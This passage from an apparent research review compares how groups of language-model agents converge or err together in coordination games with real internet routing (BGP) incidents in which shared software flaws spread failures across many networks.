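The samples are small, with one to three runs per setting. Replacing Flash-Lite agents with Pro agents also changes both the models' ability and the number of identical copies. Chong and colleagues suggest testing a group of identical mid-range agents to separate the two effects.

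Several other experiments use the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if not too many others go. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models coordinated no better than simple baselines. According to Chong and colleagues, larger models overcrowded the bar more often there, but the groups had only three or four agents, and prompts and exploration varied along with model size. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents can talk to one another, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if they responded only to attendance.

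A prompt can push every agent toward the same action. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents choose between going to a bar and staying home. Going earns 10 if attendance is below 70% and −2 otherwise, while staying home earns 1. The instructions tell every agent that going is usually the better choice. If they all follow this advice, each gets −2.

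### Populations that agree on a name

Matching is much easier for copies of one model. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters as a "name". Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

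With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group settled on one name within about 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from 26 names also reached agreement.

With only two names, the agents' early behaviour is close to best response. In one example, agents used the same name again 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Both responses amount to choosing the name the last partner chose. Two agents that only met each other could swap names forever, like the robots in the corridor. Random pairing prevents this because each agent uses its new name with a different partner.

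The groups favoured some names over others, sometimes because individual agents already preferred them. With the full alphabet available, groups always settled on A, which single agents also favoured before they had any history. But groups could also favour one of two names when single agents showed no significant preference at the start. In those cases, the bias appeared only once agents had a history to respond to. After one particular pair of failed interactions, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same pair with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

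A test of single agents without a history would miss this shared bias. It didn't stop the groups from converging, but it influenced which convention they reached. For copies of one model, it is therefore hardest to check the third meaning of "convergence survives", that the agents end at the same equilibrium as they would without mistakes.

Once a group had agreed, it kept its convention indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name. The others kept the old name unless there were more than a certain number of committed agents, in which case the whole group switched. This number was larger when groups tended to favour the old name, and it also depended on the model.

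An earlier experiment with people found this threshold to be about 25% of the group, and theoretical models predict between 10% and 40%. These figures may not apply to language models, whose threshold depends on both the model and the name. A faulty update that made some agents repeat one wrong action would have much the same effect as a committed minority, even if nobody intended it.

### Agents that cooperate instead

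In some games, agents settle on play that is not a Nash equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games. In one, agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and each unit becomes less profitable as total output rises.

Agents moved to the Nash equilibrium when prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round alone, but cooperated when the prompt gave them several rounds and indicated that both sides could gain.

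In the Cournot example, two firms each earn 15 minus their combined output on every unit they produce. At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each. The agents started at 5. In round 2, one cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, and by round 5 both produced 3.75.

Cooperation counts as a mistake in best-response dynamics. If one firm produces 3.75, the other's best response is to produce 5.625, which earns it about 31.6. But cooperation is deliberate and makes both firms better off, so a theorem about rare slips from best response doesn't apply to it.

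Cooperation in the resource game was partly instructed by the prompt, which included an explanation that both sides would gain by lowering their bids in proportion, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. In the two-agent example, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9.

Yao and colleagues also injected a single deviation into the Cournot game. In round 6, they set one firm's output to 5.625, and the other retaliated by producing 5. They then set the first firm's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other returned to 3.75. The slip did not end cooperation in this case, but it was followed by an output cut that looked like an apology. The test doesn't show whether the other agent would have resumed cooperating without that cut, or what happens when both agents slip at once and each sees the other defect.

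Cooperation faded towards the end. In one ten-round game, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and played an exact best response of 5.25 in the last round. With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on seeing each competitor's output. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, although that is all their payoffs depend on. In the road experiment, by contrast, having less information about others made the drivers steadier.

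### Agents that barely adapt

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models choose a level of strategic reasoning at the start and keep it whatever happens. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

Teo tested this with a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, so the best response in a single round is to contribute nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

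Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters across 360 combinations of settings. At every model size, contributions rose on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, whereas people in a comparable experiment reduced theirs by 0.91. The few combinations in which contributions fell all used the 3-billion-parameter model with a competitive framing.

This doesn't quite show that the agents ignored one another. When Teo told the largest model how much the others had contributed on average, each extra token in that average raised the model's own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature. People's responses are in a similar range. If identical agents respond this way, their contributions can stay level or rise. Suppose each contributes 8 tokens plus half the others' average from the last round. If they all start at 12, their contributions rise to 14,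 15, 15.5 and on toward 16. Human groups usually include some people who contribute little, and the others may reduce their contributions in response, but a group of four copies of one model has no low contributor to start that decline.

Behavior in the last round is better evidence for Teo's view. Even when the prompt identified the round as the last, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature. But this may be a limitation of small models. Teo cites a benchmark in which larger models did defect in the final round, and the Gemini agents in the Cournot game also stopped cooperating at the end.

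Raising the temperature spread the choices of copies of an agent more widely around one typical value, whereas people's choices form several clusters. Combining agents with different settings matched people better, raising the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Varying the agents may therefore be more effective than raising the temperature at making their mistakes less alike.

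### A convergence theorem for agents that learn

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks when agents that learn about each other must end up near a Nash equilibrium. The theorem concerns games that repeat forever and whose players see all past actions. It has two main conditions:

1. An agent's initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen in play. Economists call this a grain of truth.
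2. An agent's plan for the rest of the game eventually comes as close as one likes to a best response to its own predictions.

If the first condition holds, the agents' predictions become accurate for the play that actually occurs. If the second also holds, then with probability 1 play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. This equilibrium can be one that exists only because the game is repeated, such as cooperation backed by the threat of punishment. The theorem excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

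The agents may make many mistakes early on. Kang's main example is an agent that draws one guess about its opponent's strategy, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and best-responds to that guess. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two such draws would differ. For an agent that gives one strategy a 90% probability and another 10%, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 0.18. The loss vanishes as the agent becomes sure. Kang assumes here that the agent draws its guess from a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one. This assumption is demanding because the opponent is also learning, so the list has to include the opponent's way of learning.

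The theorem assumes that players' choices in each round are independent given the history. Agents can therefore err together because they read the same history, but not because they share a random seed or suffer a common shock. A shared bias that never fades violates the second condition, since the agents keep making choices that aren't close to best responses.

Identical agents may also be unable to predict each other correctly and best-respond at the same time. Two copies that follow the same deterministic rule and receive identical prompts always choose the same action. In a game that rewards choosing differently, a copy that predicted the other's action correctly and best-responded would have to choose a different action, which it can't do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them. Telling each agent which player it is, as Kang's prompts did, can break this symmetry.

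Kang tested the theory by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about price promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang ran each setting 20 times. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an action from any of the equilibria considered, and how often it followed one cooperative plan. The last column reports runs in which agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results.

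| How the agent decides | Any equilibrium | Cooperative plan | Cooperative plan, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicts the next move, then acts | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guesses the opponent's strategy, then plans | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first result column sets a low standard because, in the prisoner's dilemma, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes, and these are two of the four possible outcomes. The cooperative plan is a harder test, and only the agents that planned ahead passed it. But the language model did only part of the planning. It guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and then software simulated possible replies and picked the best. The prompt also told both copies to expect the cooperative plan. This shared belief happened to be useful, but agents from different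 developers might not have it.

### Separating correlation from error rate

Experimenters can set the error rate of language-model agents, just as analysts do in trembling-hand models. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has agents running Google's Gemma 3 12B play for 30 rounds and reverses each intended action with probability 0.1. The agents also exchange messages, and they can't be certain whether an opponent's action was deliberate. Because the error rate is fixed, this set-up can show how agents cope with a given amount of noise, but not what changes when their errors become more closely linked.

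Comparing models in the minority game doesn't separate the two either. The private random numbers reduced the correlation there but also seem to have changed how the agents chose. In the road experiment, the format of the history changed both how often agents erred and how closely they moved together.

An experimenter could separate the effect of correlated mistakes from the effect of their frequency by having software reverse agents' actions at random in two versions of the same game. In the first, the software would make a separate draw for each agent, and in the second, it would make a single draw for everyone. With 11 agents and a 10% error rate, six or more agents would have their actions reversed in about 0.03% of rounds in the first version and 10% in the second. The software would reverse each agent's actions equally often in both, so a difference in how play developed would be due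 to the correlation.

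## Observations of internet routing

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the earlier proofs treat as best-response play, has connected the internet's networks for decades. The networks make mistakes every day, and their operators have published detailed records of many of them. Most of these mistakes do little harm, but the more serious ones include several in which many routers running the same software mishandled the same message.

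### How networks choose and announce routes

In June 2026 the main routing table contained 78,792 networks, according to the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Each network announces its blocks of addresses, called prefixes, to its neighbours. A neighbour that passes on an announcement adds itself to the front of the announcement's path.

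*Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, 2002) explains that a network offers its chosen route only to neighbours whose traffic it is willing to carry. By convention, a route learned from a provider or from a peer (a network that exchanges traffic on equal terms) goes only to customers. A network that breaks this rule causes a "route leak" and may attract traffic it did not mean to carry.

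A network that leaks a route errs in what it offers its neighbours rather than in which route it picks, so a leak isn't quite a mistake in the sense used so far. Neighbours that then choose the leaked route may well be best-responding.

### How quickly routes settle

APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) found that, measured from one network, an unstable prefix in the main table takes 20 to 45 seconds on average to settle after a change. Most update messages on a given day concern between 30,000 and 80,000 prefixes, out of more than a million, so routes to most destinations stay the same from day to day. In December 2025, less than 5% of the unstable prefixes accounted for half of all updates. Some prefixes stay unstable for weeks.

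APNIC gives two likely reasons why BGP behaves so well. Most networks attach to a small, densely connected core, so paths are short. Routers also commonly wait a random 27 to 30 seconds between announcements and then send only their latest choice of route. This hides rapid switching from their neighbours but also slows convergence.

The waiting time also makes the worst case in the proofs look unlikely in practice. In Ferraioli and Penna's 21-player chain game, one network makes half a million updates in each cycle, which would take six months at one announcement every 30 seconds.

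However, routing isn't guaranteed to settle even without mistakes. *BGP Vortex*, by Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, shows that three legitimate update messages can cause persistent instability. According to the Internet Society, 21 of the 30 largest networks are susceptible because they support routing policies that violate the conditions for stability. The theorems that guarantee convergence therefore don't apply to parts of the real internet.

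### Isolated mistakes

Mahajan and colleagues made the first systematic count of routing mistakes, over three weeks in 2001 and 2002. They looked for routes that appeared and vanished within a day, then emailed the operators to ask what had happened. Misconfigurations affected 200 to 1,200 prefixes a day, or 0.2% to 1% of the routing table at the time. Nearly three-quarters of all new announcements were mistakes.

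Only 4% of the misconfigured prefixes lost connectivity, mostly because the usual mistake was a network announcing pieces of its own address block separately, and traffic still reached the right place. When a network announced addresses that seemed to belong to an unrelated network, 44% of the confirmed incidents disrupted connectivity. An error rate that combines these two kinds of mistake would be a poor measure of harm.

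More recent counts use different units, so they don't show a trend since 2002. Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) reports that an average of 1,996 networks a month, about 2.5% of all networks, leaked routes in the second quarter of 2026. Seven of the leaks were large enough for the company to class as global.

How far a routing mistake spreads depends on whether other networks check the announcements they receive. On May 1, 2025, one network leaked about 4,600 routes, and APNIC Labs recorded their withdrawal about three hours later. The leak never reached many networks, which APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) attributes to tools that compare announcements with signed records of who may announce which addresses. APNIC's own monitoring point picked up the leak only because APNIC deliberately does not run that check there.

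Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, describe a leak at the internet company Cloudflare that began with a single mistake. A routine change removed a list of addresses from a filter on one router in Miami. Without the list, the filter accepted every internal route, and the router began offering other companies' routes, including some that Cloudflare had learned from Meta, to Cloudflare's providers and peers.

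| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:25 | Automation applies the change |
| 20:26 | Monitoring stations in other networks record leaked routes |
| 20:40 | Cloudflare's network team starts to investigate |
| 20:50 | An operator reverses the change by hand |

Traffic poured into Miami, congested the link to Atlanta and ran into firewalls that discarded up to 12 gigabits per second of it.

The leak reached distant networks in under two minutes but lasted 25 minutes. The other networks had quickly adapted to the mistake and had no reason to change again until someone corrected it, so fast convergence didn't shorten the leak. The settling times above therefore describe how fast networks adjust to an error as much as how fast they recover from one. About half the misconfigurations in the 2002 data also lasted more than ten minutes.

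### A shared flaw without a shared moment

Some of the mistakes in the 2002 study had a common cause. Routers from one major vendor briefly announced too many routes while they restarted or loaded new filters. Mahajan and colleagues traced this to a software bug, the way operators wrote their maintenance scripts, or both. These announcements accounted for 22% of the misconfigured prefixes whose causes they examined, but none of those prefixes lost connectivity.

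The routers shared a flaw, but they restarted at different times, so each error stayed local. A shared flaw produces simultaneous errors only if something triggers it in many places at once. In BGP, a single message can do this because routers pass it from network to network.

### One message, many routers

Neighbouring routers announce routes to each other over a standing connection called a session. An announcement can carry extra information in "attributes", and a router that doesn't recognise an attribute may have to pass it on unread. This lets some networks adopt new features before others, but it also lets a faulty attribute travel a long way before any router checks it.

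On August 27, 2010, the RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry, announced a test route for researchers at Duke University. Romijn, in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, and Cisco (2010) describe what followed:

1. The route carried a valid attribute that nobody had announced on the internet before.
2. Routers running Cisco's IOS XR software corrupted the attribute before passing it on.
3. Their neighbours detected the corruption and closed the session, as the BGP standard then required. That removed every route they had learned over the session, not just the faulty one.

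The RIPE NCC announced the route from 08:41 to 09:08 UTC. Monitors recorded up to 20 times the usual number of updates. At the peak, 1.4% of all prefixes (almost 4,500) were changing more than 100 times in five minutes, compared with less than 0.1% normally. The announcement made about 0.5% of prefixes unreachable. Most prefixes returned to normal about 20 minutes after the RIPE NCC withdrew the route.

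The routers that closed their sessions were following the rules, and as in the chain game, their correct responses spread an error made elsewhere.

Cisco published an advisory the same day and released patches over the following two weeks. In *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010), the RIPE NCC promised to announce future experiments in advance. The same software had shown a similar fault a year earlier, when, according to Cisco (2009), one invalid message made IOS XR routers themselves reset sessions.

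In 2015 the internet's standards body changed the rule so that a router can often discard a faulty attribute or route and keep the session open, but some routers still reset it. *Unknown Attribute 28* (Aben, 2023) reconstructs an incident on June 2, 2023, in which an obsolete attribute apparently caused certain versions of Juniper's software to treat valid messages as corrupt. The messages circulated for about three hours and reached 82 of the RIPE NCC's 1,527 monitoring sessions. Aben found no unusual pattern in traffic graphs, although some networks noticed clear effects. APNIC Labs warned that a flaw in software as widely used as Juniper's could let one bad message isolate large parts of the internet.

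### When two kinds of software fail together

A larger incident began at about 07:00 UTC on May 20, 2025, when a message with a corrupt attribute, filled with zeros, entered the public routing system. benjojo (2025), in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability*, infers that one of two carriers in Asia probably added the attribute, but neither has confirmed it. Juniper routers passed the message on and kept their own sessions open, while Arista routers that received it closed theirs. Software at many internet exchanges, where networks meet to swap traffic, didn't support the attribute and also forwarded the message.

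benjojo counted around 100 affected networks and estimated that some lost their connections for up to ten minutes. The rate of update messages rose from between 20,000 and 30,000 per second to well over 150,000.

Simon (2025), in *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, asked whether others had seen the fault, and operators compared logs the same day. At one company's two sites in Virginia, 11 of 12 sessions with outside carriers failed, with the first error at 07:01:51 and the last at 07:08:08. The sessions ran to three carriers, which would normally protect a network if one carrier fails, but all three delivered the same message to routers with the same weakness.

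In the same second, another operator's router logged the message, discarded the attribute and carried on. Cisco's IOS XR, the software at fault in 2010, was among the systems that handled the attribute correctly when properly configured. The variety of software therefore limited the damage, and a mixture of AI models might do the same.

But the mixture also helped cause the harm, because the Juniper routers kept their sessions open and forwarded the message, while the Arista routers closed their sessions on receiving it. The message would have stopped at the first router if all of them had behaved like the Arista ones, and nobody would have lost a connection if all had behaved like the Juniper ones. For AI agents, this suggests testing combinations of models as well as each model alone.

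The fix was less clear-cut than in 2010. Arista had already changed how its software handled certain malformed attributes, but operators weren't sure whether the change covered this one. One operator reported trouble on version 4.29.7, and the change had arrived in 4.29.8. Updating might therefore have helped, but one report isn't enough to confirm it.

A newer case involves the "Only to Customer" attribute, a safeguard that marks routes a network shouldn't pass to providers or peers. Cloudflare was preparing to adopt it after the Miami leak. Qrator Labs' *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* (2025) reports that malformed versions of the attribute caused sessions to reset because routers reacted to them in different ways. This protection against isolated leaks had thus introduced a new source of shared faults. Qrator Radar (2025) recommends that all vendors treat such a route as withdrawn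 and keep the session open.

### Isolated and shared errors compared

| | Miami leak, 2026 | Test route, 2010 | Corrupt message, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | One router's filter | Cisco's IOS XR software | Juniper's and Arista's software |
| Scale | Congestion and lost traffic around one site | 1.4% of prefixes unstable at the peak | About 100 networks |
| Duration | 25 minutes | 27 minutes, then about 20 to recover | Probably up to 10 minutes |
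| What ended it | An operator reversed the change | The RIPE NCC withdrew the route | Not established |

These shared faults didn't last much longer than the isolated one, but more networks had trouble at once. Suppose each of the 1,996 networks that leak routes in a month did so once, independently, for 25 minutes. On average, about 1.2 leaks would be in progress at any time, and the chance of 100 at once would be negligible, yet one corrupt message disrupted about 100 networks within minutes.

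In the earlier ten-player game, a rare common shock could move play to another equilibrium, whereas routing recovered each time.

### What carries over to AI agents

Shared errors have occurred repeatedly in internet routing, even though engineers knew about the danger and had rewritten the standard to reduce it. This makes them hard to dismiss as a purely theoretical concern. The closest parallel is a group of AI agents that pass text to one another. An agent may copy a harmful passage without reacting to it, and the failure then appears several steps away, in agents that do react.

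The sizes and durations carry over less well to AI agents. Routers follow fixed rules, so engineers can find the faulty line of code, patch it and expect the fault to stay fixed, whereas a language model's mistake can depend on wording and chance. A router can also detect many corrupt messages by their format, while a wrong answer from a language model may look normal. People were also watching the routers in all these cases. The Miami leak lasted 25 minutes because an operator intervened, so it is weak evidence of how long unattended agents would take to recover.

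Nobody assigned the faults at random. Networks choose their own equipment, and those that bought Arista routers may differ from the rest in other ways. The 2010 case provides the best evidence of cause, because the RIPE NCC decided when to start and stop the announcement, and the instability followed that timing. But nobody chose which routers would have the bug. The record is also biased, because operators write up dramatic failures more often than faults that their neighbours filtered out.

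There seems to be no well-documented field case of many AI agents making the same mistake at once while responding to one another. The closest case involves robotaxis. Citing a traffic police statement, Spooky (2026) reports in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, and that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. This looks like a common shock, but nothing indicates that one car stopped because others had.

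*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July. Stalled cars could in principle delay other cars until those ran out of charge too. Showing that this happened would require logs of each car's position, charge and chosen route as the jam grew.
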